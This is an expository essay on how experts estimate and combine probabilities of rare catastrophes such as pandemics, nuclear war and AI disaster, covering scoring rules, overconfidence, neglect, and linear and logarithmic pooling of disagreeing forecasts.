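# Overconfident Risk Estimates and Collective Ignorance: How Expert Communities Combine Disagreement About Unknown Risks

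## What overconfidence, neglect and collective ignorance mean

Governments and scientists sometimes need the probability of a catastrophe that is very rare or has never happened, such as a nuclear war, a disaster involving advanced AI or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. People who know much the same facts often give very different answers. Suppose a government asks three advisers how likely a man-made pandemic of that size is this century. One says 10% and another says 0.1%. The third has read everything the other two have and declines to give a number, because any number would be a guess. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, which could decide whether the government treats the risk as a national priority or a minor concern. The government has to set its budget despite this disagreement.

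Published estimates can differ by far more than that. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In one case, two analyses of the pandemic risk from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. When estimates differ this much, at least one is badly wrong, but it is hard to tell which, and harder to say what "wrong" means for an event that may never happen.

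### Probability for events that happen once or never

Probability is most familiar as a frequency, the share of past cases in which something occurred. This meaning suits car accidents, but it fails for single events. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 100% or 0% of the time, whatever its bias, so on a strict frequency reading its chance of heads is 1 or 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case, and adds that many events, such as a particular election or war, are unrepeatable in any sense.

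The usual alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in the early twentieth century, measured belief by betting. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The adviser at 10% thinks £10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the pandemic comes, and the adviser at 0.1% thinks 10p is fair. Nobody could collect on a bet on some catastrophes, such as the end of the world, so philosophers usually take the price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

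Betting also tests whether someone's probabilities are consistent. If those probabilities break the laws of probability, an opponent can offer that person a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together lose them money whatever happens. But a person can be consistent and still be almost certain of something absurd, so Ramsey also wanted degrees of belief to be tied to the world. He gave the example of someone who habitually thinks yellow toadstools are unwholesome. The best degree of belief for that person to have that the next yellow toadstool is unwholesome, he said, is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are.

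Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, such as a forecaster's last two hundred 10% estimates, because a single pandemic can't show whether a 10% estimate was accurate.

### Scoring a forecast

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau set out a way to grade individual forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score, in its usual form for yes-or-no events, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. In both, lower is better. For the two advisers, and for a colleague who says the pandemic is impossible, the scores come out like this:

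| Forecast | Brier, no pandemic | Brier, pandemic | Logarithmic, no pandemic | Logarithmic, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize a confident miss. The Brier penalty is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

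Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the mathematics of such "strictly proper" rules. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest only when p = q. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

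A good score requires more than calibration. If two of four events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 80% for the two that happen and 20% for the two that do not. Her calibration is worse, since everything she called 80% likely happened, but she was closer to the truth each time, so she has a better (lower) score of 0.04. Seismologists call the definiteness of forecasts sharpness, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) treats a score as a joint measure of sharpness and agreement with the data.

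### Two ways of being too sure

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things psychologists have called "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. Overconfidence in risk estimates is mostly the third kind, stating more certainty than one's evidence supports.

Overconfidence can produce a range that is too narrow. If a forecaster gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value. For uncertain risks, an interval that meets this standard can look embarrassingly wide. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate that puts the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold difference. They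 worry that officials who see such a range will decide that so little is known that they can ignore the risk, when an upper end of 7% a year is a strong reason to investigate further.

A single probability can also be overconfident if it is too close to 0 or 1. The essay *Probability and Predictions* describes trivia experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Overconfidence is easy to miss when the probability of a catastrophe is put too low, because a tiny number sounds modest. Yet "one in a billion" means being 99.9999999% sure that something will not happen. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* recounts that NASA's official estimate before the *Challenger* accident was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, and that the accident happened on the twenty-fifth shuttle mission.

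Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why tiny figures deserve suspicion. An analyst who calculates a probability of one in a billion has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The analyst's figure is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Those two chances multiply to one in a million, which makes the total risk a thousand times the analyst's figure. If anything, this flaw rate is too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Nobody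 has a good way to measure the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, and if it is no higher than the analyst's figure, the correction disappears.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling probability estimate. But an estimate below one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any doubt raises it, and for the same reason doubt lowers an estimate of 99.9999%. A second, independent argument for safety helps, since it is less likely that both are flawed than that either one is. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that the realistic upper limit on that risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment contains a mistake.

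A risk estimate of one in a billion can be at least as overconfident as one of 90%. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. An estimate of 90% then puts the odds too high by a factor of about 900, and an estimate of one in a billion puts them too low by a factor of about ten million. Odds are a fair measure here because evidence multiplies them. To move from 1% to one in a billion, a person needs evidence ten million times more likely in a safe world than in a doomed one. Brier scores rank the two errors the other way round, since saying 90% adds 0.79 to the expected penalty and saying one in a billion adds only 0.0001. A record of ordinary forecasts will therefore expose this kind of overestimate quickly and this kind of underestimate hardly at all.

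### Neglect and collective ignorance

To neglect a risk is to give it no estimate and no weight in decisions, which in effect treats its probability as zero. The adviser who declines to give a number can still give the pandemic weight in decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject forecasts of AI-caused extinction as a guide for governments, but they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and do good even if the risk is negligible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings, such as "very unlikely" for 0–10%.

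Neglect begins when people treat their inability to estimate a risk as a reason not to act on it. Doing nothing is one of the options, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing else. Neglect also leaves no record, so an agency that never gave an estimate cannot be scored, whereas a forecaster who gave a probability of 0 to an event that then happened gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends numerical forecasts partly because they let people track who is consistently accurate.

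One person can be guilty of overconfidence or neglect, but collective ignorance belongs to a group. It has two forms that call for different remedies. In the first, the group lacks the information. If no laboratory has tested whether a new virus spreads through the air, twenty specialists know no more about this than one does. Their agreement is then very weak evidence, and only research will help.

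A group may also be ignorant because its members fail to share or use the information they have between them. Suppose three advisers all start at 1%, and each then learns a different and independent fact that raises their estimate to 5%. If they never talk, the government hears 5% three times and concludes that the experts agree on a modest risk. If they combine the three facts, the probability is about 59%. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *How We Fail to Know*, describes a related failure in which people hold the same true belief but each wrongly thinks the others do not, so everyone publicly goes along with a view that most of them privately reject. This would happen, for example, if worried engineers all took their colleagues' silence for confidence. In cases like these, as the handbook chapter *Group Ignorance* argues, a group's ignorance is more than the sum of its members' ignorance.

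### Why catastrophes are hard to score

Forecasts can be scored or checked for calibration only against outcomes, and catastrophes provide few. Human extinction has never happened, and the record of smaller disasters may be too thin or too old to extrapolate from. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

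The record of past events is also biased, because it can't include any event that would have wiped out humanity's ancestors, since nobody would be here to read it. Beard and colleagues discuss this under the name "anthropic shadow". No forecaster would survive extinction to be penalized for a bad forecast, and if extinction doesn't happen, a warning may have been mistaken, or people may have heeded it and lowered the risk.

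Long horizons make it even harder to tell which adviser is right. A century without the pandemic would favour the adviser who said 0.1% over the one who said 10% by only 0.999 to 0.9, or 1.11 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates every rarer risk. If the two answered different sets of questions, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of coming out ahead. Their conclusion that overestimates of rare risks are undetectable in practice is too strong as a general rule. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the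 number would fall to around a hundred thousand, and to around a thousand if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. Seismologists can run that kind of test because they can divide a region into many small cells and score a forecast for each, but a forecast of extinction can be tested in only one world.

The government with three advisers therefore cannot wait to see who was right. It has to decide whether an estimate that may be off by a factor of 100 is better than neglect, given Rowe and Beard's warning that an overconfident figure can do more harm than no assessment. It also has to decide whether to press the advisers towards consensus or let them keep disagreeing, since they may know different facts. If it wants a single number, it has to choose how to combine the two estimates it has. A simple average of 10% and 0.1% gives about 5%, while the geometric mean of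 the odds gives about 1%.

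## Whether a poor risk estimate is better than none

A risk estimate does good or harm through the decisions people base on it. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and its true probability is 1%. The expected loss is 10, so a measure that removes the risk is worth buying at any price below 10. An overconfident estimator who puts the probability at 10% would pay up to 100, while a neglectful official who acts as if it were zero would pay nothing.

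### What each error costs

If the measure costs 8, the estimator rightly buys it, while the official refuses and bears an expected loss of 10 to save 8, a net loss of 2. If it costs 50, the official rightly refuses, while the estimator spends 50 to avoid an expected loss of 10, a net loss of 40. The overestimate does harm only when the measure costs between 10 and 100, and neglecting the risk does harm only when it costs less than 10. Which error is worse therefore depends on what the available measures cost.

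Governments face many possible measures at different prices. Suppose these prices are spread evenly from 0 to somewhere above 100. A government that neglects the risk wrongly rejects the measures priced below 10 and loses 5 on average each time. A government that overestimates the risk tenfold wrongly buys the measures priced between 10 and 100, which are nine times as numerous, and loses 45 on average. The overestimate therefore has 81 times the expected regret of neglect, where regret is the loss from acting on the wrong probability instead of the right one. In general, a k-fold overestimate has (k − 1)² times the regret of neglect, so with evenly spread prices an estimate more than double the truth is worse than none.

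But real precautions range from a planning meeting to a national stockpile, and their prices differ by factors more than by fixed amounts. On a logarithmic scale, as many measures cost between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 100. That scale has no natural bottom, so the answer depends on the cheapest measure that counts:

| Spread of prices | Regret of the 10% estimate, relative to neglect |
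|---|---|
| Even, from 0 | 81 times |
| Logarithmic, from 1 | 4.8 times |
| Logarithmic, from 0.1 | 1.9 times |
| Logarithmic, from 0.01 | 1.1 times |
| Logarithmic, from 0.001 | 0.8 times |

With a lower cut-off of 0.01, the two errors are almost equally bad. Below about 0.005, neglect becomes the worse one, because the neglectful official turns down every measure that costs as little as 0.01 and is worth 10.

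The two common scoring rules correspond to these two spreads of prices. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty exceeds the best achievable by 0.0081 for the 10% estimate and by 0.0001 for an estimate of zero. The ratio is 81 again, because this excess is proportional to regret under evenly spread prices. Under the logarithmic score, the excess is 0.071 for the 10% estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. This score behaves almost like logarithmically spread prices with no cut-off, and it gives the 10% estimate the same expected penalty as an estimate of three in a million. Anyone who prefers one score to the other for rare disasters is therefore also taking a view about whether cheap precautions are common.

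A low estimate can also amount to neglecting the risk. Someone who thinks this disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening would give up at most a millionth of a unit to prevent it.

Very high stakes favour the overestimate. If the disaster cost a million units and no available measure cost more than 10,000, only the official would make mistakes. This is the usual argument for taking inflated estimates of catastrophe seriously, and it is a good one when a measure removes the risk, but few measures do. If the measure that costs 8 removes only a tenth of the original risk, it is worth 1, but the estimator values it at 10, buys it and wastes 7. Overestimates also do more harm under a fixed budget, because money spent on one risk is not available for another. If a government has 8 to spend and a rival project would save 30 for the same price, following the 10% estimate loses 20. If the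 rival project would save only 5, neglecting the risk loses 5.

### The case for made-up numbers

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still makes a decision that implies an estimate. If it rejects the measure at a cost of 8, it acts as though the probability were below 0.8%. Defenders of rough numbers would rather people chose that figure knowingly.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends even made-up statistics, arguing that they only have to beat the vague judgement people would otherwise use. In a textbook problem from medicine, 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of cancer, but most doctors answer about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten the 1% and has to guess it can still get closer than that by calculating. A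 guess of 3% gives about 20%, and even a guess of 10%, which is ten times too high, gives 48%.

That works because the doctor knows the other two figures well. When every input to a calculation is a guess, the errors can multiply, and the answer may be no better than the hunch it replaced.

Alexander's more modest claim in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* is that numbers are clearer than words. An expert team might think people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, but space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, so the team may as well give the number. He also responds to people who take a number as a claim to know a lot. A fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unidentified process with two outcomes labelled at random all get a probability of 50%. The number describes only the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who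 wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The answer would depend on how that person divided up the possibilities. If they treated "destroyed", "damaged" and "unharmed" as equally likely, it would be a third. Alexander's better argument is that nobody is in this position, since everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

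Someone who gives a subjective probability also has to set out reasons, which others can challenge or update, as Beard and colleagues point out. Suppose an adviser reaches 10% for a man-made pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory accident by the chance that the virus then spreads. A virologist who thinks the second figure is five times too high can say so, and correcting it would lower the estimate to 2%. The government can also pool the adviser's number with someone else's. If the adviser stays silent, neither is possible, and the group loses whatever the adviser knows.

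### The case against them

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, advises against making up probabilities in most cases. "Numbers should come from numbers," he writes. A fielder who tried to calculate a probability distribution for a falling ball would drop it, because the brain already handles that kind of uncertainty without words. Expressing a gut feeling as "one in a thousand" doesn't make the event happen that often, and it makes shaky reasoning seem authoritative.

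The fielder has caught thousands of balls, though, and nobody has practised on catastrophes. MichaelA (2020), in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that intuition becomes reliable when the environment has stable patterns and people get quick, clear feedback. Klein once interviewed a fire lieutenant who had ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but under questioning he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, because the fire was in the basement. A quick formula based on heat and the quality of the building would have left out the quiet. Long experience had taught him to recognise the danger before he could explain it, and no official has that kind of experience of man-made pandemics. Yudkowsky's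 advice is strongest for skilled, repeated judgements and much weaker for rare disasters, where people have had no more practice at judging by intuition than at estimating probabilities.

Yudkowsky also admits to an inconsistency that shows why numbers are useful. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. An official with the same attitudes would spend more to prevent the lottery, even though it is the smaller risk. Yudkowsky would rather live with the inconsistency than change one of the beliefs at random, which is reasonable for a private thinker but awkward for someone dividing a budget.

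Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts rough estimates but objects to people acting on them literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. A beer-rating site gets this kind of result by adding ten average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's actual reviews. By that formula the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

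Karnofsky applies the same correction to charities and threats. Let the value of ordinary actions follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has value X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the adjusted value is

(X · 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

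A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 0.1, and a claim of 100 to 0.01. Past a certain point, larger claims are worth less. This resolves "Pascal's Mugging", the thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over a few dollars.

The method needs a prior, which is itself a made-up number. GiveWell concedes that it is unclear what the average for a charity should be, or what group to take the average over. The reversal also depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the value of actions typically varies by a factor of ten either way, and that the estimate's error is also a factor of ten. A claim of 1,000 then shrinks to about 32 and a claim of 100 to 10. The adjustment is still drastic, but the bigger claim stays bigger. Karnofsky did not think his argument ruled out work on catastrophes. Commenting on the essay *Bayesian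 adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, he agreed that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies an option nor shows that it is a strong one. The overconfident estimator should still move the 10% towards whatever was believable beforehand, and move it further the weaker its basis.

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, objects to calling the uncertainty a probability in the first place. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, Stark (2022) coins the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then treating it as meaningful because it is a number. He asks the reader to imagine being one of 100 people, one of whom will die next year. Most people would put their own chance of dying at 1%. Yet if one of the 100 is named Philip, nobody says they have a 1% chance of being Philip. Stark argues that the first case may be no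 different. If someone plans to shoot the tallest person, for example, the victim isn't chosen at random. A rate of 1 in 100 becomes a probability only if the method of selection is random.

This dispute is about what probability is for. If probability is a degree of belief, a person who doesn't know anyone's height can reasonably put their own chance of being killed at 1 in 100, however the killer chooses. Stark accepts that this theory may work for personal decisions, such as how to bet one's own money, but not that it should bind anyone else. He quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who complained that a probability of one-half could mean that a coin is fair, that the speaker knows nothing, or that the speaker hasn't bothered to think. Alexander considers this ambiguity harmless because people can ask how the figure was reached. Le Cam's worry is more realistic for government, where reports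 can keep repeating a number after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

Le Cam also imagined a shopkeeper who works out the weight of his goods by comparing them in his hands. Nobody would run a shop that way when they could buy scales. But we have no equivalent of scales for unprecedented disasters, and we still have to decide what to do about them. Stark would reply that a public decision doesn't require measuring everything in the same units. The worked example assumes that deaths, money and lost freedom can all be measured that way, and he shows that even preferences among sandwiches can fail the mathematical conditions for it. That is a serious objection to the 1,000 units, and equally to a confident claim that a precaution isn't worth taking.

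In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom based on an estimate that nobody can justify to the people it restricts, such as companies that want to release their AI models openly. Insurers can base their estimates on past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts, with help from physics, to the rare large ones. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, forecasters have neither comparable cases nor a tested theory, so their estimates are guesses.

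They also expect the guesses to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world have a reason to become AI researchers, and worry about extinction may draw people to forecasting. Forecasters who are unsure within a wide range will also lean towards the top of it, because they fear the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. This last effect is less of a distortion than it looks. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05%. The average also gives the correct expected loss, so a government that wants to minimize its expected losses should use it, even if it looks too high beside 0.1%.

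Their strongest point is about expensive policies, because an inflated estimate wastes the most when the measure is expensive, as when the estimator wasted 40 on a measure that cost 50. But they also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied under the essay that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident about what raises it. The demand for justification also applies to a government that allows a dangerous technology, since it exposes people to a risk based on the belief that the technology is safe enough, which they might reasonably reject.

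Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is that a policy should do good even if the risk is negligible. Taken strictly, this allows only policies that a government would adopt even if it ignored the risk. It would exclude the measure that costs 8, which is worth buying if the risk is 1% but has no other benefit. The same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. To meet that test, a government has to say roughly how high the risk might be.

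Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss leads to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Alexander answered an earlier version of this charge in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), where he wrote that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on the wager. He is right that it doesn't, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths is an ordinary large risk. The dispute is over whether 1% is anywhere near correct.

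### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some tiny estimates come from detailed calculations rather than guesses, and these look like the numbers that even Stark and Yudkowsky could trust. But they need care as well, as Ord and colleagues showed with the calculated one in a billion that became one in a million. If X is again the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, their formula implies that

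P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The overall risk can't be smaller than the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. When the calculated figure, P(X | A), is much smaller than that product, it has almost no effect on the overall risk.

Their main cases come from particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and the stars have survived, physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. If a mistake left even a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, the risk from error alone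 would be three in 100 million, fifteen times the published figure.

The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had overlooked the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival poor evidence of safety. Their corrected risk estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The worry about flawed arguments was justified, but this flaw did not undermine the conclusion. This bears on P(X | not A), since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

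Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory of heat didn't account for radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model ignored a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As an example of calculation errors, the paper cites hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The chance that an argument is sound is then roughly P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct), and we can check each factor against some kind of historical record.

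No such record exists for P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. In discussing the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards from the stakes instead of guessing it. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

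Yudkowsky objected to both one-in-a-thousand figures in a conference talk that made this argument. He objected more strongly that no new physics paper could answer it, because someone could always say that the new paper might be wrong too. He would rather debate a general rule against experiments that nobody can prove safe, since that would remind people of all the other experiments the rule would have stopped. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. If they were stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

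Ord and colleagues also deny that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They apply the argument to their own method too. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the published one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million. This reply is only as good as the one in a million estimate, and half of that figure is a guess about what happens when an argument fails. Their reasoning is a good reason to distrust any estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't establish what figure a government should use instead. The choice of figure also doesn't always matter. In the worked example, raising the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million would justify spending only a thousandth of a unit.

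### Ranges and precautionary rules

A government that doesn't trust a single risk estimate but doesn't want to go without one can use a range. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability, and represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 10%, the government can use the range between them, and the expected loss from the 1,000-unit disaster then lies between 1 and 100. A measure that costs 0.5 is worth buying at every probability in the range, and one that costs 150 is worth buying at none, so the government can decide on both without settling the advisers' disagreement.

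For anything in between, it helps to work out how likely the disaster would have to be for the measure to break even. A measure that costs 8 breaks even at 0.8%, so the advisers can discuss whether the probability is above or below that instead of arguing about its exact value. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends a related method, robust decision making, which means looking for measures that perform acceptably across many possible futures instead of the best one under a single forecast.

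Writing the range down also shows how much better information would be worth, as MichaelA notes in reply to the objection that numbers discourage further research. Suppose the government thinks each adviser equally likely to be right, and the measure costs 30. The average expected loss is 50.5, so the government should buy the measure now. If a study could first reveal which adviser was right, the government would pay 30 half the time and accept an expected loss of 1 the other half, for an average of 15.5. The study is therefore worth up to 14.5. Someone who had settled on 10% or neglected the risk would see no reason to commission it.

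An honest range for the risk of an unprecedented disaster may be too wide to guide a decision. In practice, indecision then leaves current government policy in place, which often means neglecting the risk.

Using a range also leads to a well-known puzzle about bets. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster between 0.1% and 10%, and can pay 4 for a ticket that pays 100 if it happens. The ticket could be worth anything from 0.1 to 10, so she declines. She then declines to pay 94 for a ticket that pays 100 if the disaster doesn't happen, since that is worth between 90 and 99.9. Together the tickets cost 98 and pay 100 whatever happens, so she has turned down a certain profit of 2. She will buy both if she considers them together, but governments often decide on one programme at a time.

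A precautionary rule avoids indecision by settling in advance which way to err. Under weak versions, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, but judging what is cost-effective still takes at least a rough probability. Strong versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. They require no probability, and they suit cases where the harm is irreversible and the activity is easy to do without. But stopping an activity can be dangerous too. A ban on risky virus research might prevent a laboratory leak but also delay a vaccine, so a rule against any choice that could lead to catastrophe would forbid both the research and the ban.

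Under a milder form, the government acts on the worst probability in its range. With these two advisers, it would pay up to 100, as the overconfident estimator would. If the true probability is 1%, the government makes all of the same mistakes, and a single adviser with an alarming estimate is enough to determine the policy.

Another rule is to choose the action with the smaller maximum regret. Buying a measure at cost c wastes up to c − 1 if the low estimate is right, and refusing it loses up to 100 − c if the high one is right. Under this rule, the government buys the measure if c is below 50.5, as it would if it averaged its advisers' two estimates to get 5.05%.

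## Ways of combining probabilities that disagree

A government that averages forecasts of 10% and 0.1% gets 5.05%, but other ways of pooling them would give very different numbers. The differences are easier to see in a larger panel. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.0001%, so that the highest forecast is 200,000 times the lowest.

### The formulas

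The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. A government could give more weight to forecasters with better records, but the examples here use equal weights unless they state otherwise. For this panel the linear pool is 5.2%, and the forecaster at 20% supplies 4 of those 5.2 points.

The median is the middle forecast, which is 1% here. It suits a panel whose members are equally likely to err high or low, and where a few may be wildly wrong.

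The logarithmic pool works with odds, o = p/(1 − p). It is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, turned back into a probability:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and P = O/(1 + O).

The panel's odds are about 0.25, 0.053, 0.010, 0.001 and 0.000001. The fifth root of their product is 0.00266, so the pooled probability is about 0.27%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or "log odds", gives the same result.

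The three pools react differently when one forecaster changes their mind:

| Panel | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.0001% | 5.2% | 1% | 0.27% |
| Lowest forecast falls to one in ten billion | 5.2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Lowest forecast falls to zero | 5.2% | 1% | 0 |
| Highest forecast rises to 90% | 19% | 1% | 0.54% |

When the lowest forecast falls by a factor of 10,000, the logarithmic pool falls by a factor of 6.3, the fifth root of 10,000. The linear pool hardly changes, because the lowest forecast contributed almost nothing to it.

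If any panel member forecasts exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero because it multiplies the members' odds, unless another member says 100%, in which case the formula is undefined. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore allow this kind of pool only for people who give every possibility a nonzero probability. An analyst can replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Replacing a zero with one in a million gives a pooled probability of 0.27%, and using one in ten billion gives 0.04%.

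Extremizing is a further step that anyone can apply to a pooled probability. It raises the odds to a power a greater than 1, which amounts to

t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 1.5, the linear pool of 5.2% becomes 1.3%, and the logarithmic pool of 0.27% becomes 0.014%. The justification is that the forecasters hold different information, which together supports a more confident answer than any one of them would give.

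### Rival models or separate evidence

The right formula depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose they rely on five rival models of the world, exactly one of which is correct, and nobody can tell which. The chance of catastrophe is then the probability that each model is correct times the risk under that model, added up over the five. This is the linear pool, with those probabilities as weights. Lowering one model's forecast, even to zero, removes at most that model's term from the sum.

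Independent evidence has to be combined differently, because each piece multiplies the odds. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and move to 25%. Each has found evidence worth 3 to 1 against, so someone with both findings would have evidence worth 9 to 1 against and should say 10%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 25%. Extremizing that 25% with a = 2 gives exactly 10%, and in general n forecasters who start at 50% and hold fully independent evidence need a = n.

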